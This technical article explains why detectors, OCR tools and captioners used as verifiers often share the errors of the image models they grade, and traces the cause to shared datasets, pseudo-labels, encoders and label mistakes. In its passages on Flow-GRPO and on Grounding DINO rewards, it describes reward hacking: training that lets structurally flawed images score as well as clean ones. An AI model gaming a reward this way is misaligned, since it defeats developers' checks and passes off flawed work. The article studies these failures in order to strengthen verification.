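# Shared blind spots of narrow verifier tools and the models they grade

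## What verifier tools do and what a shared error is

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, so a user can upload a photograph and ask for a description. A text-to-image model draws a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Both make mistakes that a person would spot at a glance. A VLM may mention a fork that isn't in the photograph, and a text-to-image model asked for four cups may draw five. Developers want to look for such mistakes in far more outputs than people can check, so they leave most of the checking to software.

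The *policy model*, or policy, is the model whose outputs need checking. The term comes from reinforcement learning. A *verifier* is any system whose verdict on an output serves as a score, a filter or a training reward. A large VLM can be a verifier, but *narrow verifier tools*, each of which does one perceptual task, do much of the checking. An object detector marks where objects are in an image. An optical character recognition (OCR) tool transcribes the text in an image. A captioner describes the image in words. These tools are fast and need little compute, and a person can inspect what they return.

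A check is useful only when the tool is right and the policy is wrong. If both learned from the same images or contain the same vision encoder (the network that turns an image into the numerical features the rest of the model uses), the tool may accept the mistakes it is meant to catch.

### One check of each kind

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) describes a detector check that developers of image generators still use. Suppose the policy draws a picture for the prompt "a photo of a bench and a dog". Mask2Former, a detection network trained on the labelled photographs in MS COCO, returns a list of objects, each with an outline, a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. The program keeps the detections with confidence above 0.3, and the picture passes if they include a bench and a dog.

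Other prompts need more steps. If the prompt gives a number, the count has to match. The program also raises the confidence threshold to 0.9 for these prompts, because the detector tended to return extra low-confidence boxes for several objects of one type. For relative position, the program compares the centres of the boxes. For colour, it cuts out the object, greys the background and gives the crop to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a phrase match. The prompts only name objects from the 80 types that COCO labels, all of which the detector was trained on.

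In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) check the sentences that a VLM policy writes to describe an image. A parser extracts the object names from each sentence, and two open-vocabulary detectors, which can look for any named object rather than only those on a fixed list, search the image for them. An object counts as factual if both detectors find it and as hallucinated if neither does. If the detectors disagree, the program ignores the object.

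The text check is closer to proofreading. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, trained an image generator on prompts for a sign with a given wording. An OCR tool reads the finished picture, and the program computes the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn the string it read into the string in the prompt. With E for the edit distance and L for the length of the requested string, the score is

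r = max(1 − E/L, 0).

If the requested text is "GRAND OPENING" (13 characters with the space) and the tool reads "GRAND OPENNG", one letter is missing and the score is 1 − 1/13, or 0.92. The formula compares the request with the tool's reading, so if the sign shows "GRAND OPENNG" but the tool reads "GRAND OPENING", the score is 1.

A captioner allows a looser comparison, for prompts that a list of objects can't cover. In an early example, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". LLaVA, an open VLM, described each generated picture, and a text-similarity measure called BERTScore compared the description with the prompt. According to the paper, details raise the reward only "to the extent that those visual details are legible to the VLM".

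*TIT-Score* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to prompts that average more than 250 words. A VLM describes the picture without grading it. A second model then turns the description and the prompt into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. In a version that needs more compute, a large language model judges the similarity instead. The paper compares the metric with 12,832 human choices between two pictures for the same prompt. With the small VLM Gemma 3n E4B writing the descriptions, the vector version matched the human choice 64% of the time, compared with 59% for the best earlier metric tested and 50% for random guessing.

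### From verdict to score, filter or reward

A benchmark score is an average of verdicts. In GenEval, each picture passes or fails, and the program averages the results within each of six tasks: single objects, pairs, counts, colours, positions, and two objects with two colours. The model's score is the mean of those six averages. IF-XL, the best of the open-source models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, scored 61%. Detector errors raise or lower the score, and they can change which of two models ranks higher if one draws in a way the detector handles badly.

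When a verifier is used as a filter, its verdict decides what goes into a training set. *Automated Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation for Underwater Litter Detection* (Vincent and De Schutter, 2026) describes a pipeline that inserts artificial litter into real underwater photographs to train a litter detector. An existing detector first scores every image, and the pipeline discards any image where the detector's confidence in the inserted object is below 0.5. This removed 11% to 25% of the images, with more removed in murky water. Vincent and De Schutter consider the discarded images mostly failed or unrealistic. Some may have been good pictures of litter that is hard to see, which would be more useful for training, but a confidence score cannot distinguish them from the failures.

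Text-recognition (OCR) tools do the same job for pictures with writing in them. In the pipeline of *TextGround4M* (2026), a dataset for training image generators to place text, a VLM writes a caption with all visible text in quotation marks, and an OCR tool reads the same image. The pipeline discards the image if more than 70% of the pieces of text that the OCR tool finds match nothing in the quotation marks. The recipe in *LLaDA-Image* (2026), which describes an image generator with a fully open training procedure, separates the caption writer from the checker even less. Two VLMs write the captions, and one of them, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then compares each caption with its image and removes captions that invent objects or misquote text. For the captions that Qwen3.6 wrote, policy and verifier are the same model. It may still catch some of its mistakes, since judging a finished caption is a different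 task from writing one, but its visual perception is no better when it checks than when it writes.

Peng and colleagues' detectors also act as a filter, but indirectly. The pipeline pairs a sentence the detectors confirmed with one they contradicted, and training on these pairs makes the policy more likely to write sentences like the confirmed ones. Hallucinated objects fell by about 92% on one benchmark and 65% on another.

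A reward uses the tool's verdict during training. In Liu and colleagues' method, the policy draws a group of pictures for one prompt and the tool scores each. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes pictures with a positive result more likely and pictures with a negative result less likely. For counting, the reward is 1 minus the relative error in the number of objects, so a picture with three cups earns 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. Only score differences within the group affect training, so if a clean picture and a flawed one get the same score, training does not push the policy away from the flaw.

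The GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%, and text accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. The same kind of check that supplied the reward produced these scores, so Liu and colleagues also tracked separate measures of image quality, which barely changed.

### Right and wrong verdicts

A verdict can go wrong in two directions.

| | Verifier passes the output | Verifier fails the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
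| **Output is wrong** | False acceptance; a *shared error* if the verifier makes the policy's own mistake | Correct rejection: the check has caught a mistake |

A false acceptance is any wrong output that the verifier passes, including a false statement that a tester made up. A shared error is a false acceptance in which the policy itself made the mistake. For example, a VLM writes that a fork lies beside the plate when there is only a knife, and the detector draws a box around the knife and labels it "fork". Both systems have mistaken the knife for a fork, and the record lists the fork as confirmed.

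False rejections are easier to find, because a developer can go through the outputs that failed. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for steering image generators towards what the prompt asks for, used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 of its pictures that GenEval's evaluator had failed. GPT-5.5 classified 190 of them as meeting the prompt. It is a model too, so the exact number should be treated with some caution, but its errors are unlikely to account for such a large gap. The audit covered only failed pictures, so it gives no information about wrong pictures that passed. Finding those means checking the outputs that passed, which are usually much more numerous and which nobody has a reason to doubt.

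### How overlap changes what gets through

Take a list of statements about pictures, all of them false, such as "there is a fork on the table" for a table without one. The policy asserts some of these and the tool would accept some. Then

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

an identity that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use to study pairs of language models. The symbols have these meanings:

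- p₁ is the share of the false statements that the policy asserts.
- p₂ is the share that the tool accepts.
- FA is the share on which both do so, which makes it the rate of shared errors.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two sets of errors. It is zero if they overlap only as much as chance would produce, positive if they overlap more and negative if they overlap less.

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap expected by chance. Each square root is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no quantity with that rate, and multiplying the correlation by both converts it to a share of statements. The formula does not include true statements, so a tool's false rejections do not affect it.

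Suppose that, out of 1,000 false statements, the policy asserts 100 and the tool would accept 100, so both error rates are 10%. If the errors are independent, the tool accepts 10 of the policy's 100 mistakes. If it accepts 60 instead, FA is 0.06 and the excess over chance is 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. The product of the two standard deviations is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so ρ is 0.05/0.09, or about 0.56.

| Of 1,000 false statements | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Overlapping errors (ρ = 0.56) |
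|---|---|---|
| Policy asserts, tool accepts | 10 | 60 |
| Policy asserts, tool rejects | 90 | 40 |
| Policy does not assert, tool would accept | 90 | 40 |
| Policy does not assert, tool would reject | 810 | 860 |

Neither error rate has changed. The policy still asserts 100 false statements and the tool would still accept 100 false ones, but the tool now catches 40 of the policy's mistakes, down from 90.

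Suppose users also see 900 true statements from the policy, along with the 100 false ones, and either tool accepts 855 (95%) of the true ones. Without a check, 10% of the policy's 1,000 statements are false. A tool whose errors are independent accepts 865 statements, of which 10 (1.2%) are false. The overlapping tool accepts 915, of which 60 (6.6%) are false. The independent tool therefore cuts the share of false statements by about 88%, and the overlapping tool cuts it by about a third.

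A standard test would not reveal the difference, because both tools judge 1,755 of the 1,900 statements correctly, an accuracy of 92.4%. The tools differ only in how many of the false statements they accept are ones this particular policy would assert, and the tester draws up the false statements without regard to the policy. A developer therefore cannot learn from a published accuracy figure how well a tool catches the errors of the developer's own model. The share of the policy's mistakes that the tool accepts, FA/p₁, does measure this. It is 10% in the independent case and 60% in the other. It is also the only practical measure for an image generator, because there is no list of statements in advance and the policy produces the pictures to be judged.

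Accuracy still limits the overlap, which cannot be larger than either set of errors. FA is therefore never above the smaller of p₁ and p₂. (It is also never below p₁ + p₂ − 1, but that matters only for systems that are wrong about half the time or more.) If the tool would accept 20 of the 1,000 false statements, at most 20 of the policy's 100 mistakes can get through, whatever the correlation. About 2 would get through by chance, so correlation can raise the number tenfold even for a tool this accurate. The limit also makes ρ hard to interpret on its own, because a value that looks moderate can be the largest possible. With rates of 10% and 2%, ρ is only 0.43 even when every error of the tool coincides with an error of the policy.

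### Three faults that look alike

A developer who finds wrong outputs among those the tool accepted knows that the tool failed. Three different faults can cause this, and each needs a different repair.

The simplest fault is a high overall error rate: the tool is often wrong, whichever model's outputs it grades, and a better tool would help. A tool that was once adequate can develop this fault over time. When Ghosh and colleagues introduced GenEval, they had annotators judge 1,200 images, two thirds from two generators of the day and the rest from a web collection. The program agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed judges of this sort fail to keep up with newer models, a problem they call benchmark drift. The 190 disputed rejections in the EPIC audit fit that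 account. The excess errors there were false rejections, which lower a good model's score without letting any mistakes through.

A model's error rate doesn't show whether it fails on the same items as other models. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current VLMs on photographs edited to remove one essential part of an object, such as a kettle's spout or a bicycle's handlebar. Asked whether the part was visible, the models answered correctly for 94% to 100% of the intact originals but only 40% to 70% of the 452 edited images. All nine missed the same 73 edited images. If their errors were independent, their individual miss rates would predict less than one such image. If any one of these models were the policy and any other the verifier, the verifier would accept all 73 mistakes, and so would a panel of the other eight.

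Part of that overlap probably arises because some missing parts are harder for any system to notice than others. The correlation ρ includes both these cases and those where two models have learned to make the same mistake, and the cause doesn't affect how many mistakes go undetected. Individual annotators, though, answered correctly on 98% of the images without knowing which ones were edited.

The remaining fault is that a tool can miss a whole class of defect. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, collected 202 pairs of generated pictures, one clean and one with a visible structural flaw such as a duplicated limb or a warped racket. Used as a reward, the open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, scored the clean one higher in 46 and scored the flawed one higher in 13. A detector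 reports whether a racket is present, so it can score a warped racket as highly as a normal one. Text recognition tools can miss malformed letters in a similar way. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TextPecker*, tested PP-OCRv5, a widely used OCR tool, on generated images. It recovered 72% of the normal English text and 92% of the Chinese, but on a test of spotting malformed characters, scored from 0 to 1, it got 0.00 for English and 0.02 for Chinese. It outputs only standard characters, so it cannot report that a stroke is missing.

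In the formula, this last fault looks different from an overlap of errors. Within a class of defect that the tool always accepts, p₂ is 1, the term with ρ drops out, and FA equals p₁, so every mistake of that kind gets through. Because the tool's verdict never varies within that class, a developer who looks there only for correlated errors will find none. This can happen even if the policy has learned nothing in common with the tool, so replacing the tool with one that was trained on different data but returns the same kind of output may change nothing.

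## How shared training data and vision encoders cause the same mistakes

A policy and a verifier from different developers can still make the same mistakes, because many developers use the same public datasets and pretrained encoders. A mistake can reach both systems in four ways: they learned from the same labelled photographs, one learned from the other's output, they contain the same vision encoder, or the labels they learned from were wrong. Several of these often apply to the same pair.

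### The same labelled photographs

COCO, the dataset used to train GenEval's detector, has 2.5 million labelled objects in 328,000 images, according to *Vision Language Transformers* (2023), a survey of models that combine images and text. More than 164,000 of those images also have written descriptions, so the same photographs can be used to train both a detector and a captioner. Visual Genome has 108,000 images, with boxes, descriptions of image regions and relations between objects. Essentially every model in the survey that trained on public data used Visual Genome, which is also among the most popular datasets for training object detectors.

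These collections reuse each other's pictures. *Learning Visual Grounding from Generative Vision and Language Model* (2024) lists COCO as the image source of Visual Genome. *GLIPv2* (2022), a paper on an open-vocabulary detector, mentions that LVIS, a dataset with over a thousand object types, also uses COCO images. A model can therefore have trained on COCO photographs even if its list of datasets doesn't include COCO.

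The table below compares six detector versions and two VLMs. Cheng, Misra and colleagues trained separate versions of Mask2Former on four datasets (*Masked-attention Mask Transformer for Universal Image Segmentation*, 2021), and GenEval uses the one trained on COCO. The two Grounding DINO rows and the row for OWL-ViT, the predecessor of OWLv2, come from *Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). *YOLO-World* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2024) and *YOLOE* (2025) describe open-vocabulary detectors built for speed.

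*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) presents LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, and *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) lists the model's 665,000 training samples by source. *IAA* (2024) describes a VLM with a version specialised in locating objects.

| Model | COCO | Objects365 | Visual Genome or GQA | Flickr30k | Other sources include |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
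| Mask2Former (COCO version) | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Grounding DINO T | – | yes | yes | yes | captioned images |
| Grounding DINO L (largest mixture) | yes | yes | yes | yes | Open Images, RefCOCO, captioned images |
| YOLO-World | – | yes | yes | yes | captioned images with machine-made boxes |
| OWL-ViT | – | yes | yes | – | – |
| YOLOE | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 (VLM) | through RefCOCO | – | yes | – | OCR-VQA, TextCaps |
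| IAA (VLM, object-locating version) | yes | yes | yes | yes | RefCOCO, LLaVA-1.5's samples |

Every open-vocabulary detector in the table shares Visual Genome or GQA training data with LLaVA-1.5, and Mask2Former shares COCO photographs with it. IAA's list contains all four of Grounding DINO L's main sources.

Some developers reduce the overlap. Cheng, Song and colleagues removed COCO images from their copies of GQA and Flickr30k so they could test fairly on COCO. Removing shared images doesn't stop datasets from labeling the same types of object. Liu, Zeng and colleagues point out that Objects365 covers nearly all of COCO's 80 object types, so a detector trained on Objects365 without any COCO images still learns mostly the same everyday objects.

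Liu, Zeng and colleagues added COCO to the training mixture of Grounding DINO, an object detector, and measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects with fewer false boxes. The score rose from 48.5 to 56.1 on COCO's own test images, but only from 21.9 to 22.3 on LVIS, and it fell from 17.7 to 17.4 on ODinW, a collection of varied detection tasks. The detector mostly gained a better fit to COCO's photographs and labelling habits. A VLM that trains on the same photographs and labels can pick up the same habits, and then the two will agree for reasons that have little to do with what is in the picture.

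The table shows where this can happen but not how often, which depends on the architecture, the image resolution and the rest of the training mixture. For newer models, even the overlap in training data is hard to establish. *Grounding DINO 1.5* (2024) describes its training set as over 20 million images from publicly available sources. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a mixture of public and proprietary data with more than 10,000 object categories. A developer who pairs these two models cannot tell from these descriptions how many training images they share.

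### One model's output as another's training labels

A *pseudo-label* is a training label produced by a model rather than a person. If the policy learned from labels that the checking tool produced, the two agree partly because of that training, so their agreement is weaker evidence that either is right.

In the extreme case, the policy copies the tool perfectly. Both then have the same error rate p, the correlation ρ is 1, and the formula for shared errors gives

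FA = p² + p(1 − p) = p.

The tool accepts every mistake the policy makes, however accurate both are. No real model copies its teacher this closely, but several have learned much of a skill from the kind of tool that might later check them.

To train DeepSeek-OCR, a VLM specialised in reading text, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) labelled 20 million web images with PaddleOCR, an open text-recognition toolkit. Half the images contained Chinese text and half English. PP-OCRv5, which missed malformed characters in the test by Zhu and colleagues, belongs to the same toolkit. When a tool of this kind reads a malformed letter as the normal one, the label contains the normal letter, and a model trained on that label learns to make the same mistake. A developer who then compared DeepSeek-OCR's transcripts with PaddleOCR's would find that they agree on the malformed letter.

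Other parts of the same training set do not carry this risk. Wei and colleagues used programs to draw 10 million charts, 5 million chemical formulas and a million geometric figures, so the labels existed before the pictures. For 30 million PDF pages, they extracted the text stored in the file, which required no text recognition except where an OCR tool had earlier added that text to a scanned page. For 4 million of those pages, they also wanted the position of each paragraph, so they again used models, one to find the layout and others to read the text.

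Labels can pass through more than one model. For less common languages, Wei and colleagues trained an existing OCR model on small patches of PDF text, then used it to label 600,000 more samples. They also propose using DeepSeek-OCR to generate training data, at more than 200,000 pages a day on a single graphics processor. A VLM trained on those pages could learn a misreading from PaddleOCR even if its developers never used it.

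General-purpose VLMs are trained with the same method. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how specialised OCR models labelled 30 million images and the older Qwen2.5-VL refined the labels, "without any human annotation". A version of Qwen2.5-VL also rewrote the captions of the training images, guided by the original web text. Newer Qwen models have followed, and *GroundingPI* (2026), which presents a model for locating objects, compares models up to Qwen3.8. A developer who uses one Qwen model to check another should consider that the older one may have written some of the newer one's training data.

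Filtering pseudo-labels with a second model removes many errors, but it leaves exactly those that the two models share. Cheng, Song and colleagues made part of YOLO-World's training data in this way:

1. A simple program extracted noun phrases from the captions of web images.
2. GLIP, an older open-vocabulary detector, drew a box for each phrase.
3. CLIP scored how well each box matched its phrase, and each image its caption, and the program discarded the low scores.

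The result was 821,000 boxes on 246,000 images. If GLIP draws a box around a knife for the word "fork" and CLIP gives the match a high score, the box stays, and YOLO-World learns to label similar knives as forks. Cheng, Song and colleagues expected the positions of these boxes to be imprecise, so they left the boxes out of the part of training that teaches position. They still gave the names full weight in training, and a verifier depends on those names being right.

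Captioners have supplied labels on an even larger scale. The training data for *InternVL* (2023) include 663 million captions that the captioner BLIP and CLIP models produced for web images. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the paper by Betker, Goh and colleagues on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, gives the clearest account of how a captioner's faults reach a later model. The team built a captioner on top of CLIP features, used it to describe every training image, and trained the generator on 95% synthetic captions and 5% original ones. This made the generator follow prompts much better, and human raters preferred its pictures to those of the competitors tested.

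The captioner also often invented a genus and species for botanical drawings, even when the drawing had the details written on it. With birds, it invented the species or left it out. Betker and colleagues report that DALL-E 3 is unreliable with such names, and one of the failures they print is a picture for the prompt "Arum dioscoridis". DALL-E 3 is also unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of". They attribute both problems to the captioner, which was also unreliable about where objects are. This is their diagnosis rather than the result of an experiment, but the mechanism is simple enough to be plausible.

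If the same captioner also served as the verifier, its consistent mistakes would have a different effect from its inconsistent ones. Suppose it consistently calls one species of arum by another's name. A generator trained on its captions would learn to draw the wrong plant for that name, and the captioner would pass the picture because it makes the same error. Its mistakes with left and right are inconsistent, and a better captioner would fix them. To detect the wrongly named plant, the developer needs a source of plant names that the captioner didn't influence.

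Betker and colleagues measured a mild form of the same effect. They trained one image generator on human-written captions and others on synthetic captions written by a captioning model, then used CLIP to score how well each generator's pictures matched a set of test captions. The generators trained on synthetic captions scored slightly higher when people had written the test captions, and their lead was much larger when the captioning model had written them. A generator's measured advantage can therefore depend on whether the same model wrote both its training captions and the test captions.

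### The same vision encoder

A VLM gets all its visual information about a picture through its vision encoder. If the encoder turns two different pictures into nearly the same features, the later layers have little information for telling them apart, however capable those layers are. A policy and a tool that contain the same encoder therefore start with the same limits, even if they share no other training data.

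Many of the systems described so far use CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA-1.5 uses it, OWL-ViT is built on it, DALL-E 3's captioner worked from CLIP features, and DeepSeek-OCR runs an image through part of a segmentation model called SAM and then through CLIP. GenEval uses CLIP to check colours. Grounding DINO instead uses an image network called Swin Transformer, and YOLO-World uses only CLIP's text encoder. If OWL-ViT checks a description by LLaVA-1.5, the two systems share an encoder family and training images, whereas Grounding DINO and LLaVA-1.5 share only training images.

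*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a way to find what CLIP misses. CLIP learned from images paired with text, so its training does little to make it encode details that captions seldom mention. DINOv2, another encoder, learned from images alone. The researchers ran images from two large collections through both encoders and compared the features of each pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. They kept pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. These are "CLIP-blind pairs", which CLIP encodes almost identically even though DINOv2's features for the two images clearly differ.

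The test used 150 selected pairs of images, with a question about the difference in each pair, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model had to answer correctly for both images to get credit for the pair, so guessing would earn 25%. People answered 95.7% of the single questions correctly, which means they got at least 91% of the pairs. All the VLMs tested scored below 25% except Gemini and GPT-4V, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people.

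The researchers then sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, including orientation, counting, colour, text and viewpoint, and tested ten CLIP-type encoders on 15 pairs per pattern. Larger encoders with more training data did better on colour and on the state of objects, but the other seven patterns stayed hard for all ten. The best encoder averaged 39.3%. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two VLMs that contain a CLIP encoder, each had scores across the nine patterns that correlated with CLIP's at above 0.7.

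This number correlates nine category averages, so it doesn't measure whether the two systems fail on the same items. CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 could each get 20% of the orientation pairs right and still succeed on entirely different pairs. Calculating the error correlation ρ requires both systems' answers on every item. With only nine data points, the estimate is also imprecise. By the standard approximation, a correlation of 0.7 from nine points has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.93.

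The researchers also ran a more direct test by changing the encoder. They retrained LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, with a weighted sum of CLIP and DINOv2 features instead of CLIP features alone, and kept the rest of the training the same.

| Share of DINOv2 in the mixture | CLIP-blind pairs answered correctly | Score for following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (CLIP only) | 5.5% | 81.8 |
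| 50% | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| 75% | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| 100% (DINOv2 only) | 13.4% | 68.5 |

The encoder was evidently responsible for some of the failures, since nothing else had changed. The model became worse at following instructions, because CLIP's features are easier to connect to language. A second version avoided most of that decline by feeding the language model both sets of features side by side. It answered 16.7% of the pairs correctly and scored 82.8 for following instructions, but the language model had to process twice as many image features. With LLaVA-1.5, the share of pairs answered correctly rose less, from 24.7% to 28.0%, and the instruction score fell from 84.7 to 82.7.

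However, the test favours DINOv2, because the researchers selected pairs that DINOv2 separates and CLIP does not. Adding DINOv2 was therefore bound to look useful. DINOv2 presumably has its own pairs that it can't separate, and a test made of those could well favour CLIP. This matters less for checking, because a verifier doesn't need better vision than the policy if it reliably detects what the policy misses.

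An encoder's limits can also lead two models to invent the same detail. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* reports that LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated much less when its input images had a higher resolution. The paper's explanation is that training descriptions often contain details too fine for the encoder to resolve. The model has to produce these details without seeing them, so it learns to state what is likely. Two models with the same encoder and similar training descriptions would learn similar guesses. If the policy mentions a wine glass on a restaurant table, a captioner might confirm it even though neither model can make one out.

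These scores date from late 2023, so they don't show how well current models perceive images. Qwen3-VL starts from a newer encoder, SigLIP-2. Its predecessor, SigLIP, averaged 37.8% on the nine patterns, compared with 19.3% for the original CLIP. Qwen3-VL's developers also continued to train the encoder along with the rest of the model, which can repair some blind spots and make two models that started from the same encoder less alike. But better vision does not make errors independent, since nine current VLMs still shared many of their misses in the test by Luo and colleagues.

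### Mistakes in the labels

The labels themselves are also often wrong, and POPE, a popular test of hallucination, shows the consequences. It asks a VLM questions such as "Is there a laptop in the image?" about 500 COCO photographs, and takes its answer key from COCO's labels. Each image has three questions about labelled objects, where the expected answer is yes, and three about unlabelled ones, where it is no. One variant of the test picks the unlabelled objects at random, another picks objects that are common in the dataset, and a third picks objects that often appear together with those in the picture.

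For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 images and agree on each answer. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. Most of the wrong "yes" labels came from lookalikes. COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, and parsley on a plate as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels mostly involved objects that are hard to spot, such as a person behind glass.

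Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 VLMs. They ranked the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects it finds.

| Model | Rank and F1 on POPE | Rank and F1 on corrected labels | Share of "yes" answers on POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1st (90.1%) | 10th (91.3%) | 54.0% |
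| Ovis2-4B | 3rd (89.9%) | 1st (94.2%) | 46.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 4th (89.7%) | 12th (91.1%) | 52.8% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12th (88.7%) | 2nd (94.1%) | 43.7% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14th (87.4%) | 4th (92.9%) | 41.2% |

The ranks changed a lot partly because only 1.4 points separated first place from twelfth in the original scores. Where the label is wrongly "yes", a model gains a point for answering yes and loses one for correctly identifying the scooter. The old labels therefore favoured models that readily answer yes, and these are the ones that fell.

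The published counts also give a lower bound on how often the models repeat the annotators' mistakes. In the variant with random absent objects, InternVL2.5-26B gave 60 false "yes" answers by the old labels and 111 by the corrected ones. The correction changed about 140 labels from "yes" to "no". At most 60 of the 111 false answers were on questions already labeled "no", so at least 51 were on the relabeled ones. The model therefore said yes to at least 36% of the objects that the annotators had wrongly marked as present, compared with 4% of absent objects chosen at random. Across the 17 models, this minimum ranges from 12% to 50%, compared with 1% to 7% for random objects.

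Not all of this is learned from labels. Parsley does look like broccoli, and a model that had never seen a COCO label might confuse them too. Random absent objects are also an easy comparison. When asked about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, InternVL2.5-26B answered yes 24% of the time, much closer to 36%. The counts show that models and annotators make the same mistakes far more often than by chance, but not how much of that overlap comes from visual resemblance and how much from training.

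There is good reason to expect training to contribute, because it rewards a model for repeating the labels, right or wrong. Take all training photographs of scooters, and suppose the annotators labelled a share q of them "motorcycle". The model can't tell from a new scooter what the annotator will have written, so it gives some probability s that the label is "motorcycle". With the usual training loss, its average penalty is

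L(s) = −q ln s − (1 − q) ln(1 − s),

which is smallest at s = q. If annotators call 70% of scooters motorcycles, the model does best by giving every scooter a probability of 0.7, and when asked whether there is a motorcycle, it says yes each time. If annotators only slip in 5% of cases, the best value is 0.05 and the model says no. Occasional slips mostly disappear in training, while a consistent habit passes to the model. The developers of LLaVA-1.5 came to a similar view from experience, and suggest that VLMs may be robust to a few errors in their training data.

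A detector trained on the same labels is pushed towards the same q. It will then confirm the policy's mistake of treating a scooter as a motorcycle, and a low confidence threshold, such as GenEval's 0.3, makes this easier. If the detector's confidence follows the share of labels, a picture of a scooter can pass as a motorcycle when annotators have called only about a third of scooters motorcycles. The policy itself answers yes only when that share exceeds a half.

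A developer who tests the detector on COCO's validation images won't notice the error, because annotators labeled those images with the same habits and the test counts the confirmed scooter as correct. Neuhaus and Hein could repair the test with two people and 500 images. Many models already score above 90% on the repaired test, however, and Neuhaus and Hein recommend using harder tests such as DASH-B alongside it. Fixing the training labels would require checking COCO's 118,000 training images and retraining the models that learned from them.

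## Why rare objects are missed by tool and model together

A policy and a tool that share no images, labels or encoder can still make the same mistakes, because the same objects are rare in nearly every dataset. People, cars and dogs appear in a large share of photographs on the web. Many more types of object, known as the *long tail*, appear only a few times each. Models tend to recognise and draw these types badly. If the policy gets an object wrong for lack of examples, the tool probably had few examples of it too.

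### Counting concepts in training data

Web datasets come without a list of what each picture contains, so researchers have to estimate how often a concept appears. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly objects but also scenes and activities. They searched for them in five collections of captioned images, the largest with 400 million pairs:

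1. A program reduced the words in each caption to their dictionary forms and indexed them. For a name of several words, it kept the captions that contained all of them.
2. RAM++, a model that tags images with names from a given list, searched the images.
3. The final count included only pairs where both the caption and the image matched.

The last step matters because the caption and image shared no concept in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset. RAM++ may miss rare concepts, which would make them look even rarer, but the main result also held with counts from captions alone.

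In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) searched only captions but handled synonyms more carefully. A language model listed other names for each concept, such as "running shoe" for a sneaker. A second model discarded captions that used a word in another sense, such as "tiger shark" in a search for tigers. The researchers checked samples by hand and adjusted the definitions until more than 85% of the retained captions were right. They could not measure how many captions the search had missed.

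Both counts are extremely uneven. More than two thirds of the concepts that Udandarao and colleagues counted were almost absent relative to the size of the datasets. They also compared four datasets and found that concept frequencies correlated at 0.63 to 0.97 between them, although the datasets differ in size, source and filtering. Training a tool on a different web dataset therefore changes the pictures it learns from, but mostly the same concepts remain rare.

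Deliberately balancing the training data helps less than one might expect. The developers of MetaCLIP, a CLIP-style model, collected images for 500,000 search phrases and capped each phrase at 20,000 images. According to Parashar and colleagues, the average phrase still had only about 1,200 images, and more than half had fewer than 50. Presumably, the web contained few additional images for those phrases.

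### Frequency and performance

Udandarao and colleagues then tested 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. CLIP's accuracy at naming pictures rose by a roughly constant amount each time a concept's frequency grew by a constant factor. In a formula,

A ≈ a + b · log₁₀ f,

where A is the accuracy on a concept, f is the number of training pairs that contain it, and b is the gain from a tenfold increase. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples helps about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. The scores of the image generators followed a similar trend.

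Models might do better on frequent concepts only because the training data contain more near-copies of the test images for those concepts. To check this, the researchers removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a dataset of 200 million and used models trained on the rest. Accuracy fell, but the models still did better on more frequent concepts. The same was true of models trained on 30 million synthetic images with a different mix of concepts.

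The *Let It Wag!* test was built from the 290 rarest concepts, which include eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. On its 130,000 images, 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. Among larger models, the gap narrowed as scores rose, with each extra point on ImageNet accompanied by about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

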